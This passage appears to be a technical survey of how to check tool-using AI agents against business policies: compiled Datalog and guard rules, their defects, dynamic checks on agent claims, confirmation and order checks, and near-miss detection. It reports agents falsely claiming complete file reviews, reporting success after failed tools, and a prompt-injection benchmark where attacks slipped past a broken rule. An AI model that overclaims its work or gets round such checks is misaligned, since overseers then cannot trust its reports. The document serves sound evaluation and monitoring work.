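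Datalog is much more limited than Python, which has advantages for policy rules. Evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer. A program can also analyse the rules before anyone uses them, for example to find two that contradict each other or one that makes another redundant. Because rules can refer to themselves, a short rule can trace information through any number of steps. Palumbo and colleagues use this to block an e-mail to an outside address if its content depends on both a confidential file and an untrusted document.

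FORGE guarantees that a call never runs if the rules deny it, provided every relevant call passes through the gate and the facts supplied to the rules are correct. A model may translate the policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues state that this translation "carries no formal guarantee". They recommend testing it by looking for policy requirements with no rule and for rules with no basis in the policy.

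With the gate, the average task success of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on τ²-bench's airline tasks, and from 86.3% to 87.4% on its retail tasks.

### Defects in model-written rules

None of these results shows how often a model writes a rule that cannot work, or what is wrong with it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted such defects for the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. Their compiler works in four passes:

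1. A program splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each one comes from.
2. A language model turns the clauses into candidate rules. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. A program tests each candidate for structural defects and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It also merges duplicates and drops candidates without a majority across the five rounds.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

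The second pass used Gemma 4 26B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The model picks a condition from a fixed list and names the tools that the rule should guard, but it doesn't write any code. People prepared the list of 34 conditions for three domains in advance and wrote a function to evaluate each one.

For the 24-hour rule, the model linked the cancellation clause to a condition called "cancellation_ineligible" and to the cancellation tool, but a hand-written function for that condition does the date calculation. Yu and colleagues have published the rules but not the hand-written functions, so outsiders can't examine how the system decides whether a booking is less than 24 hours old.

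A rule can be either a *forbidden* rule, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a *precondition*, which blocks a call until its condition holds. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it.

The third pass found structural defects in 29 of the 79 airline candidates and 7 of the 53 retail candidates:

| Fate of the candidates | Airline | Retail |
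|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for read-only tools (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool in the domain can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to all tools, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| **All structural defects** | **29** | **7** |
| Dropped for lack of a majority | 3 | 1 |
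| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| **Rules in use at the end** | **10** | **5** |

The worst defect came from the retail policy's requirement to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two customer look-up tools, which are the only means of authentication. The rule would have stopped every conversation at its first step if used as a gate, and would flag the first look-up of every run if used in an audit.

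In the airline domain, the model attached the confirmation rule to eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed the customer's consent just to look up a flight. Five other candidates applied the travel insurance condition to the tool that changes flights, which has no argument for the information the condition needs.

A rule can also fail silently if it reads an argument that a tool doesn't have. Yu and colleagues found this when they applied the compiler to AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In the workplace chat part, one rule was supposed to block messages to unknown recipients. It read an argument called "recipient", but several of the tools it guarded have no such argument, so it never blocked calls to them. Attacks got through in 15 of 105 cases.

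A further check found the mismatch and replaced the condition with a broader one, after which no attack got through. But the broader rule blocks any target the user hasn't named, so success on tasks without an attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### How the mechanical checks work

Finding these defects takes neither a proof nor a language model. The program only compares lists of names. Let T be the set of tools that a rule guards, W the set of write tools, and E the set of tools that can satisfy the rule's condition. The program then makes these changes:

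- For a confirmation rule, it replaces T with T ∩ W, so only write tools remain.
- It removes from T any tool that has none of the arguments the condition reads.
- It replaces T with T \ E, so a rule can't block the tools that would satisfy it.

The program rejects the rule if T is empty at the end, or if the condition depends on tools in E and the domain has none of them. For the retail authentication rule, E contains the two look-up tools. With them removed, the rule still applies to ten other tools and no longer blocks the tools needed to meet its own condition.

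The program examines each rule separately, so it can miss a problem that arises from two rules together. For example, two rules both pass even if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and the system loaded it without reporting a problem.

The checks are still needed with a better model. When Yu and colleagues used a hosted frontier model for the second pass, 6 of its 91 candidate rules read an argument that the tool they guarded doesn't have. The model also produced an authentication rule that would have blocked every call, because it guarded all 14 airline tools and the airline domain has no tool for authentication.

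To measure what each check contributes, they drew a new set of candidates, 69 for the airline and 46 for retail, and kept it fixed. They then repeated the third pass with one check switched off at a time, and finally with none at all:

| Check switched off | Airline: rules | Airline: unable to work | Retail: rules | Retail: unable to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Rule blocks its own solution | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
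| Confirmation only for write tools | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tool has the argument | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Condition can be satisfied | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Rules for all tools | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Contradictory rules | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All of them | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

With every check switched off, most of the rules in both domains could not work. The effect is larger than the sum of the effects of removing each check alone, which suggests that the checks often catch the same problems. The zeros for the confirmation check slightly understate its effect. Without it, the airline's confirmation rule again applied to eight read-only tools, but Yu and colleagues did not count the rule as unable to work because it still functioned.

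The study's definition of "unable to work" closely matches the defects that the checks target. A rule counts as unable to work if it blocks its own solution, if no tool can satisfy it, or if its tool lacks the argument the rule needs. So the experiment shows that these defects are common and that the checks remove them, but it doesn't test whether the remaining rules are correct.

The finished rules had a large effect as a gate. With Gemma 4 26B as the agent, the share of write calls that broke a separate, hand-written set of rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The starting figures are considerably lower if a single yes from the customer counts as approval for several changes. Writing the rules by hand brought no advantage in task success on the airline tasks, where the agent succeeded 47.6% of the time with the compiled rules, 42.8%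 with the hand-written set and 39.2% without a gate.

### Rules that work but have the wrong meaning

A rule can pass every mechanical check and still misstate the policy, as does the one Yu and colleagues use to explain their method. The compiler turned the airline policy's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-update tool for any basic economy booking. The rule passes the checks because its condition is on the list, the tool exists and the tool has the right argument. But the agent also uses this tool to change the cabin, which another part of the policy allows for basic economy if the flights stay the same. The rule therefore blocks permitted upgrades.

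The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets on recorded runs did not reveal it. The hand-written rules agreed with all 228 of the compiled set's airline refusals. Yu and colleagues found the error only when they had a model judge review a sample of refusals and compared its verdicts with the transcripts. In that sample, all 15 refusals under this rule involved only a change of cabin. The researchers identified four of them as clear mistakes.

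In the telecom domain, one compiled rule reversed the policy. The policy tells the agent to make sure a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. This rule also passed every structural check, and Yu and colleagues found the error only by replaying the rule on recorded runs.

Other rules are too weak. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, the policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for that event. The compiled rule required only that the user had asked for some change. In one run, the user asked for an e-mail to be sent, and the rule let the agent create an event that an attacker had requested.

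A clause that never becomes a rule can't be checked. The compiler produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 fell under two clauses that had no rule. One concerns where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item.

Reviewers can catch some of these errors by comparing each rule with its source, and Yu and colleagues store the original sentence with every rule for this purpose. A reviewer would catch the reversed telecom rule this way, but probably not the basic economy rule, which matches its sentence exactly. The exception is elsewhere in the document, so the reviewer would need to know the whole policy. The same is true of the 24-hour rule, where a function based on that sentence alone would flag every business-class customer who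 cancelled on the third day.

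## Dynamic checks: comparing the agent's words and actions with tool results

Even a perfect translation of the retail policy into code would not catch the agent's miscount of T-shirt options in the invented run. The policy doesn't state how many options the shop has, and the number changes with the stock. The correct number appears only in the tool result the agent had just received, so catching the mistake requires a dynamic check.

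### Four things to compare

The instructions for AgentRx's model judge list four things that dynamic checks cover: computation, the accuracy of reported data, the validity of arguments, and consistency with tool output. Barke and colleagues don't define them further, and they overlap. In the retail shop, they could correspond to these questions:

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Computation | Does the total that the agent quotes equal the sum of the prices in the order? |
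| Accuracy of reported data | Does the delivery address in the agent's message match the one in the order record? |
| Validity of arguments | Is the order number in the call the one that the customer gave? |
| Consistency with tool output | Did the tool return "cancelled" before the agent reported a cancellation? |

Computation is the easiest to check, because a program can redo it. Sharma and colleagues found 11 cases on τ²-bench in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did arithmetic in its message, although its instructions required a calculator tool. In one, it added $248 and $259 and got $507. A static rule requiring the calculator would flag this message, but a dynamic check that repeated the addition would pass it, because the sum is right. If the agent had used the calculator but typed in the wrong price, the static rule would pass the message and the dynamic check would flag it.

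To check the data an agent reports, a program must identify which values in a tool result matter. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software around the agent stores a "receipt" for every tool call, with the number of results and selected facts such as names, prices and dates. The software signs each receipt with a key that the language model can't access, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. A program then compares the agent's statements with the receipts.

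Basu tested this on 1,800 made-up scenarios, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. The program caught 87.6% of the wrong counts and 91.3% of the false claims that a search had found nothing. Most of these errors came from changing one detail in an otherwise correct answer, so the mistakes that agents make on their own may be harder to catch. Some statements also have no matching value in the tool results. If an agent writes that Alice seems worried about a deadline, the program can confirm that Alice sent e-mails, but not that she is worried.

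A tool call's arguments can be wrong in form or wrong for the particular customer. In one τ-bench run from the AgentRx collection, the agent tried to remove part of an order with a tool that can only swap items. It first left out the replacement item, then tried to replace the item with itself. A static rule could catch both errors, since neither depends on who the customer is. But an order number with two digits swapped can look valid, so a check needs the number from the customer's message to catch it.

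A tool call with correct arguments can still have the wrong effect. In another τ-bench run, a customer wanted to cancel only the garden hose in a pending order. The agent told the customer that this was possible and called the cancellation tool with the right order number and an accepted reason. The tool can't cancel single items, so it cancelled the entire order. A check on the order number would pass this call. To find the mistake, a check would have to compare the item the customer wanted to cancel with everything in the order.

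AgentRx also had trouble with this run. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, tested AgentRx on it with GPT-5-mini. AgentRx attributed the failure to a much earlier message in which the agent had written to the customer and called a tool at the same time. The policy does forbid that, but the violation had nothing to do with the lost order.

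Checks for consistency with tool output compare a tool's result with what the agent concludes or does after reading it. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs with safety problems, gives the example of a tool that returns a failure while the agent reports success or continues with steps that depend on the tool's success. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a simpler test. It marks a run as fabricated if the log contains no tool output but the final answer presents a result or action as coming from a tool. Refusals and statements of intent don't count, since a sentence like "I will look that up" contains no result.

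### The T-shirt check, line by line

Barke and colleagues published the complete code of the T-shirt check. The version below works the same way, with simplified names and fewer lines:

```python
 1  def tshirt_count_matches(run, k):
 2      text = agent_text(run[k])
 3      found = re.search(r"(\d+)\s+available", text, re.IGNORECASE)
 4      if not found:
 5          found = re.search(r"(\d+)", text)
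 6      if not found:
 7          raise ValueError("no number in the message")
 8      stated = int(found.group(1))
 9
10      result = None
11      for i in range(k - 1, 0, -1):
12          if is_tool_result(run[i]) and called(run[i - 1], "get_product_details"):
13              result = run[i].text
14              break
15      if result is None:
16          raise KeyError("no earlier product result")
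17
18      variants = json.loads(result)["variants"]
19      counted = 0
20      for variant in variants.values():
21          if variant.get("available") is True:
22              counted += 1
23      return stated == counted
```

In the original run, the guard condition applies only at step 7, and only if the agent is speaking and mentions T-shirts. The equivalent step in the invented run is step 4, where the agent says that 11 options are available.

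Line 2 takes the text of that message. Line 3 looks for a number followed directly by "available", as in "11 available options". The phrase "11 options are available" doesn't fit this pattern because other words come between the number and "available", so line 5 takes the first number in the message, which is 11 here. Line 8 converts the characters "11" to the number 11, because Python treats the two as different.

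Lines 10 to 14 search backwards through the run for the product tool's result, starting at the step just before the message. At each tool result, line 12 checks whether the agent called the product tool in the step before. The loop stops at the first match, which is the most recent product result. This matters if the agent looked up the product twice and the stock changed in between.

Line 18 parses the result as JSON and takes the list of variants from it. Lines 19 to 22 count the variants marked as available. In the invented run, that is 10 of the 12 variants. Line 23 compares 11 with 10 and returns False, so the check raises a flag.

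The original function also prints the number it found in the message, the availability of each variant and the final count, so a reviewer can see which two numbers differed and where each came from.

A language model wrote this function, but it runs without one. The comparison gives the same result every time, and the count is correct however long the list is. Finding the number the agent stated is less reliable, because a different number earlier in the message can cause a false alarm.

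### Reports that the agent's own record contradicts

Agents newer than GPT-4o also make statements that their own tool results contradict, and some are more serious than a miscounted T-shirt. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on five tasks that involved reviewing every file in a folder, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to read in full.

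To measure what an agent had read, a program identified the lines that occur in only one file. It counted a file as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in a tool result. A file name in a command or a list didn't count. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and decided what the agent had claimed about its coverage.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. Its report then fell into one of three groups:

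| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Doesn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admits the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The models differed in how they misled the reader. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and left the gap unmentioned in 54. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

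The measurement is lenient, since reading one line of a long file counts as reading the file. But it requires a complete record. Claude Sonnet 5 handed parts of the work to subagents (helper agents it starts) in 61 of 100 runs, and the software stores their activity separately. Smyth and colleagues had to add these records to the main run's record. Otherwise, the program would have marked files as unread even though a subagent had read them.

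### Static rules and dynamic checks compared

Static rules and dynamic checks can have exactly the same form. They differ mainly in when a model or programmer writes them and what that author has seen:

| | Static rule | Dynamic check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | the policy and tool descriptions | the task and what has happened in the run |
| Time of writing | once, before any run | during or after each run |
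| Scope | every run in the domain | one run, often a single step |
| Reuse | until the policy or tools change | little or none |
| Cost | shared by all runs | new model calls for every run |
| Typical error | a misread clause or missing exception | the wrong reference value |

Errors in static rules and dynamic checks also spread differently. A static rule with a missing exception produces the same false alarm in every run where the exception applies. A reviewer who understands one of these alarms can correct the rule and remove them all. A faulty dynamic check affects only one run, but correcting it doesn't help the next run, which has its own checks. Someone can also read ten static rules before using them, but is unlikely to read ten new checks for each of a thousand runs.

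"Static" and "dynamic" describe only when the checks are written, and AgentRx evaluates both kinds on a recorded run. The names can confuse programmers, for whom static analysis means examining a program's code without running it.

Programmers also use "dynamic invariant" to mean the kind of property that Daikon infers from recorded executions, as in The Fuzzing Book's *Mining Function Specifications*. Properties inferred from the T-shirt run alone would all hold in that run, so they couldn't reveal the miscount. AgentRx instead prompts a model for what should have been true.

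Some comparisons with tool results can use the same check for every run. Basu's program can compare statements with receipts in any conversation because someone has specified in advance which fields of each tool's output count as facts. Smyth and colleagues used one method to measure coverage in all 1,140 runs. Matching prose to data is difficult. A general rule that "every count must equal the count in the tool result" would need a way to determine that "11" refers to T-shirts and not to a delivery date. A model that has read the run can identify what the number refers to and write a check for it.

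Barke and colleagues measured how much each kind of check helped their judge to diagnose failures. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, used 29 failed τ-bench runs, with GPT-5 as the default model, and repeated each test three times:

| Checks given to the judge | Found the critical step | Named the right kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Static only | 41.4% | 28.7% |
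| Dynamic only | 43.7% | 36.8% |
| Both | 48.3% | 39.1% |

With 29 runs and three repetitions, each percentage summarises 87 judgements. Static and dynamic checks differ by only two judgements in the middle column, which means very little, and by seven in the last column. Dynamic checks may help more there because a wrong count points directly to a misread tool result, though the sample is small. The percentages measure diagnosis, and a check can help the judge find the right step without being correct itself.

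### When a check adopts the run's mistakes

A model that reads a run before writing a check can copy the agent's errors into the check. Suppose a customer gives an order number and the agent makes the same typo when it looks up the order and when it cancels it. The model could write a check that the cancellation uses the same number as the look-up, and this check would pass. A check that compared the cancellation number with the one in the customer's message would catch the mistake.

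Software testing has a similar problem. A common way to generate tests is to record what a program does now and treat that as correct. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) explains that such tests can detect later changes but not faults the program already has.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often language models write tests that enforce a fault, meaning that the tests pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct code. They took 145 past changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and inserted faults that the projects' own tests didn't catch. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. Most of the others gave the same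 result on both versions.

The procedure explains much of this. The model revised each test until it passed on the faulty code, for up to six rounds. Existing tools use the same criterion and throw away tests that still fail, although a failing test may have found a real fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests to count them. A system that revised its dynamic checks until the run passed would have the same defect. AgentRx doesn't require its checks to pass, and the T-shirt check is useful because it fails on the run it was written for.

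Removing the revision step probably doesn't eliminate the risk. In an earlier experiment, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model only had to decide whether a given test expectation was correct. It recognised correct expectations less often when the code it saw contained a bug, and in the paper's example, it justified its answer by citing what the code did. A model that reads an agent's confident but mistaken statements could make a similar error.

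An agent's run offers some protection that a faulty program doesn't, because the tool results and the customer's messages don't come from the agent. A well-designed dynamic check compares the agent's statement or argument with a reference value from one of these other sources. The T-shirt check, for example, takes 11 from the agent's message and calculates 10 from the tool result. If its last line had compared the stated number with a fixed value of 11, copied from the conversation, the check would have passed. The protection also depends on accurate tools. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) discusses tool output that can mislead an agent, for example by omitting that a list is incomplete.

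### Writing checks in one pass or step by step

AgentRx can generate dynamic checks in two ways. In one-shot generation, a model reads the complete run and writes all the checks at once. In step-by-step generation, the model writes new checks at each step and sees the run only up to that point.

A model that sees the complete run can use later evidence, such as a customer's complaint that the agent cancelled too much. But it also sees every later message that repeats an early mistake, which could make the mistake look like an established fact. Step-by-step generation avoids this and lets the model focus on one part of a long run at a time. However, the model still sees the step under test, including the agent's claim, so it can accept an error there too.

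The evidence on which method works better has changed between versions of the paper. In February 2026, Barke and colleagues reported that one-shot generation was better on τ-bench. The judge found the critical step in 54.0% of cases with the best one-shot setting, compared with 41.4% with the best step-by-step setting. On the much longer runs of Magentic-One, one-shot checks lowered the judge's accuracy from 31.8% to 25.0%. Step-by-step checks raised accuracy from 42.0% to 45.7%, but only on a subset of 27 shorter runs, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

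The current version covers 170 failed runs, and its results don't support its description of step-by-step generation as "consistently" better. Step-by-step generation is clearly better on RelWork, a newly added set whose steps contain a lot of text. On τ-bench, when the judge also had a checklist of questions about each kind of failure, one-shot generation scored 42.7% and step-by-step 39.3%. On Magentic-One, one-shot scored 36.4% and step-by-step 35.6%. With 44 Magentic-One runs and three repetitions, that is a difference of one judgement out of 132, so it's best treated as a tie. The τ-bench difference is also small, but it isn't evidence for the step-by-step method.

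Step-by-step generation also requires far more reading. If a run has n steps with an average of L tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), one-shot generation reads the run once, which takes nL tokens. Step-by-step generation reads one step, then two, then three, and so on:

L + 2L + … + nL = L × n(n + 1)/2

This is (n + 1)/2 times as much. The τ-bench runs in the February version average about 37 steps of 133 tokens, so the total rises from roughly 4,900 tokens to 93,000, or 19 times as many. For Magentic-One, with about 50 steps of 330 tokens, it rises from about 16,500 to 420,000. These figures leave out the policy and tool descriptions, which the model may also have to read at every step. Model providers often charge less for repeated text, so the price can rise less than the number of tokens.

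Barke and colleagues put the cost at $0.05 per run for the judge alone and $0.18 with one-shot checks. Both are cheap compared with paying a person for the 20 minutes they need per τ-bench run, but the costs add up for a company that wants to audit every conversation.

A cheaper model reduces the cost considerably. Phan and colleagues at Huawei ran AgentRx with GPT-5-mini, configured to minimise cost, and paid about $2.46 for 73 runs, or 3.4 cents each, at June 2026 prices. Their own system, which shortens the run with ordinary code and then makes a single call to the same model, cost $0.42 for the same runs.

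Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. In the same test, AgentRx took an average of 147 seconds for a Magentic-One run and 328 seconds for a τ-bench run, although the τ-bench runs were less than half as long, possibly because only τ-bench has a policy, which gives AgentRx more to check. Five minutes per run is acceptable for an overnight audit, but a customer in a live conversation wouldn't wait that long for the agent's next action.

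One-shot generation is therefore the more sensible default for finished runs of τ-bench length, since step-by-step generation costs more and hasn't shown a reliable benefit there. Step-by-step generation makes more sense for runs with very long steps, as in RelWork, and for checking an agent while it is still working.

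## Checks on order, confirmation and missing look-ups

The cancellation call in step 7 of the invented retail run has the right order number and an accepted reason, but the customer never confirmed the cancellation. The call itself doesn't show this, so a check has to search the earlier steps for her confirmation. A check also has to search earlier steps to test rules about sequence, such as identifying the customer before opening her order, and to test whether the agent made the required look-ups before it changed anything.

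### A before B

The simplest order check needs only the names of the tools the agent called, t₁ to tₙ. Suppose the policy requires a look-up before a cancellation. There are two ways to write that down:

- *Both occur, in order*: there are steps i < j where tᵢ is a look-up and tⱼ is a cancellation.
- *No cancellation without a look-up*: for every step j where tⱼ is a cancellation, there is an earlier step i where tᵢ is a look-up.

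They sound alike but give different verdicts:

| Calls in the run | Both occur, in order | No cancellation without a look-up |
|---|---|---|
| look-up, cancellation | pass | pass |
| look-up only, because the agent rightly refused | fail | pass |
| cancellation, look-up, cancellation | pass | fail |

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates compliance tests from procedure manuals, provides both versions under different names. A rule that has to hold in every run should normally take the form "no cancellation without a look-up". Requiring both the look-up and the cancellation makes sense in a test case whose author already knows that the agent should cancel.

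Missing calls may be a bigger problem than calls in the wrong order. Anand and colleagues ran six models on 285 generated tasks, five times each, and sorted the 10,895 failed checks. In 76% of them, either a required call or the call that the order depended on was missing.

A check that looks only at tool names also passes runs it should fail. In τ-bench's retail shop, the agent must identify the customer before it does anything else. Such a check would pass a run in which the customer look-up returned "user not found" and the agent carried on anyway, or one in which a customer identified herself correctly and then gave the number of somebody else's order.

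Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, write the rule with three extra conditions: the look-up succeeded, the user it returned owns the order, and the order exists. Their system, Agent-C, is a gate, so it has to know who owns an order before the agent opens it, and it gets this from the database. An auditor has an easier job, because the order's owner appears in the result of the call under test. With simplified names, the check could be:

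```python
def owner_identified_first(run, k):
    owner = run[k].result["user_id"]
    for step in run[:k]:
        if step.tool in ("find_user_by_email", "find_user_by_name"):
            if step.result == owner:
                return True
    return False
```

The guard condition returns 1 when the agent opens an order and the tool finds it. A failed customer look-up returns an error message, which doesn't equal the owner's ID, so the function keeps searching. The function accepts both of the policy's identification methods. The rule that Kamath and colleagues print mentions only the e-mail look-up, so on its own it would block a customer who had properly identified herself by name and postcode.

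Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without the gate, and GPT-5 followed them 83.7% of the time. Both reached 100% with the gate, because the design guarantees conformity to the rules as written.

### A correct answer by a forbidden path

Some order checks compare the agent's whole path with an expected one. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a tool for testing recorded runs before developers release a new version of an agent. In one test case, a user asks for the details of product SKU-42, and the expected path is a single step, a direct product look-up. The agent instead searches the catalogue for "wireless mouse", then looks up SKU-42 and answers that it is a wireless mouse. The answer is correct, the product data support it, and the agent was allowed to use both tools.

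AgentTrustCI can compare paths in two modes. Strict matching requires exactly the expected sequence, so it flags this run for the extra search. Relaxed matching requires the expected steps in the right order but allows others in between, so it would pass the run. In either mode, a test case can also list steps that must never occur and steps that must not occur twice.

The extra search seems to have done no harm. Gupta lets the workflow's owner decide whether such a step is acceptable, which seems right, since an extra step that opened another customer's file would matter a great deal. For most customer-service work, relaxed matching with a list of forbidden steps looks like the better default, because agents rarely follow the same sequence twice and strict matching would flag every harmless extra step.

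There is little evidence for AgentTrustCI itself. It classified all 55 of its test cases correctly, 30 with a planted fault and 25 without. But Gupta wrote both the cases and the checks and used no live agent, so the result doesn't measure the false-alarm rate in real use. The path comparison also checks only tool names, so an agent that looks up one order and cancels another would pass.

### Confirmation before a write call

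Confirmation is a harder case of "A before B", because A is a piece of conversation. Barke and colleagues print the check that AgentRx generated for it. Whenever the agent makes a write call, a language model marks three criteria:

1. An earlier message from the agent describes this particular action and contains the same order number or user ID as the call.
2. After that description and before the call, the customer explicitly agrees, for example with "yes" or "go ahead".
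3. For an exchange or a change of items, the agent reminded the customer to make sure she had listed every item, and the call matches the items she confirmed.

The invented run fails the first two criteria because the agent never described the cancellation, so the customer had nothing to agree to.

The criteria are slightly weaker than the policy, which requires the agent to list the details of the action. An agent could meet all the criteria by describing a return and giving the order number, without saying which card would get the refund. A program could do part of the check by comparing the order number in the agent's message with the one in the call. Recognising consent needs a model, and people disagree about what counts as consent.

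AgentRx ignores any criterion that the model marks as unclear, which gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. This avoids some false alarms, because the instructions direct the model only to the customer's last message and the agent's messages in the two or three steps before the call. If the agent got a yes and then made a couple of look-ups before the write call, its description of the action may fall outside those messages, and a fail would be wrong. The rule also sets aside the third criterion when the agent is only cancelling an order.

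This check is supposed to find something missing, but its instructions tell the model to mark a criterion as unclear if the "required evidence is missing or ambiguous". In the invented run, evidence of consent is missing because the agent never asked for consent. A model that took the instruction literally would mark the first two criteria as unclear and pass the step. Another might record a clear fail because the relevant messages contain no description. Whether the check catches such an obvious violation therefore depends on how the model interprets this instruction. Giving the model the whole conversation and stating that the absence of any description is a clear fail would remove most of this uncertainty.

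The rule's drawbacks depend on how many cases are doubtful. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 write calls. The customer clearly agreed to 80 of them and clearly didn't agree to 8. The other 12 are doubtful, and a careful reviewer would call 3 of those violations.

| Treatment of doubtful cases | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, as in AgentRx | 8 | 8 | 100% | 73% |
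| Fail | 20 | 11 | 55% | 100% |

Passing unclear cases is reasonable for AgentRx's own purpose, since a false alarm can send its judge to the wrong step. But an auditor who wants to know how often customers didn't consent would miss 3 of the 11 violations this way. Instead of using either row of the table, the auditor can have a program save the unclear cases separately for a person to read, since the model's reply includes a mark and a reason for each criterion.

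### Write calls without the necessary look-up

An agent can also skip a step that the customer never sees. Suppose a customer of the τ-bench airline gives her reservation number, says she booked this morning, and asks to cancel. The agent cancels without opening the reservation. If she told the truth, the final database is correct because she cancelled within 24 hours of booking, but if she didn't, the cancellation violates the airline's policy.

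Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM call the lucky version a *near miss*, or latent failure. In their other example, a patient asks a clinic's booking assistant for an appointment, gives his customer number and says he is a Gold member, which affects the price. Almost every agent they tried accepted his claim without looking up his membership.

To detect a near miss, a program has to identify which look-ups were necessary. Rabinovich and colleagues do this using the guard functions that ToolGuard generates from the policy. A function that tests the 24-hour rule has to fetch the booking time, so its code contains a call to the reservation tool. If the function can't check the rule without that information, the agent couldn't have made an informed decision without it either.

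The definition follows from this. Let w be a write call and G(w) the guard functions that apply to it. R(g) is the set of look-ups in the function g, and E(r) is the set of look-ups that supply the same information as r, including r itself. Then:

w is adequately informed ⇔ for every g in G(w) and every r in R(g), some look-up in E(r) occurs before w

A near miss is a write call that isn't adequately informed, in a run that nevertheless ends in the expected state. The program finds them in four steps:

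1. Go through the run and stop at each write call.
2. Run the guard functions for that tool with the arguments of the call.
3. When a function requests a look-up, search the earlier steps of the run for the same look-up, or for another one that returned the same information.
4. If the search finds nothing, record a near miss.

For the cancellation, the guard function requests the reservation's details in step 3. The outcome depends on what the agent did earlier:

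| Before cancelling, the agent | The search finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| opened the reservation | the same look-up | informed |
| listed all the customer's reservations with their details | an equivalent look-up | informed |
| relied on the customer's statement | nothing | near miss |

The definition is too strict in one respect, because it requires every look-up in every guard function, even when the agent doesn't need them all. For example, the airline's policy allows a cancellation if the booking is recent *or* in business class, so an agent that has confirmed the booking is in business class doesn't need the booking time. This hardly matters for cancellations in the airline tasks, because one reservation record contains both facts, but it could cause false alarms in a company that stores them separately.

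It is also lenient, since a look-up counts whether or not the agent used the result. An agent that opens the reservation but ignores the date still counts as adequately informed. If the booking is too old, the guard function will catch the violation.

### How often six agents skipped a look-up

In March 2026, Rabinovich and colleagues published tests of six models on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-verified, the corrected edition of the benchmark. Each model attempted every task four times, for a total of 200 runs per model, and GPT-4.1 simulated the customer.

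| Agent | Runs with a write call | Near misses, share of all runs | Near misses, share of runs with a write call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 6.1% | 8.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 8–17% comes from the last column. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rate of 7% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2.5, based on human annotation. The annotator and the program found the same number of near misses, 14 for each model, but the 7% is a share of all 200 runs, while the headline figure is a share of the runs with a write call. Claude made a write call in 116 runs and Kimi in 97, so their rates by that measure are 12.1% and 14.4%.

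Dividing by runs with a write call is more informative, because an agent that changes nothing can't have a near miss. But it also lowers the rate for an agent that makes too many write calls. Qwen2.5-72b has the lowest rate in the last column partly because it made write calls in 144 runs, often when it shouldn't have, and it failed more tasks than any other model.

The paper's introduction describes the same 8–17% as a share of *successful* runs, but the table gives it as a share of all runs with a write call. Some of those runs ended in the wrong state, so by definition they can't be near misses. The rates among successful runs with a write call would be higher, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate them.

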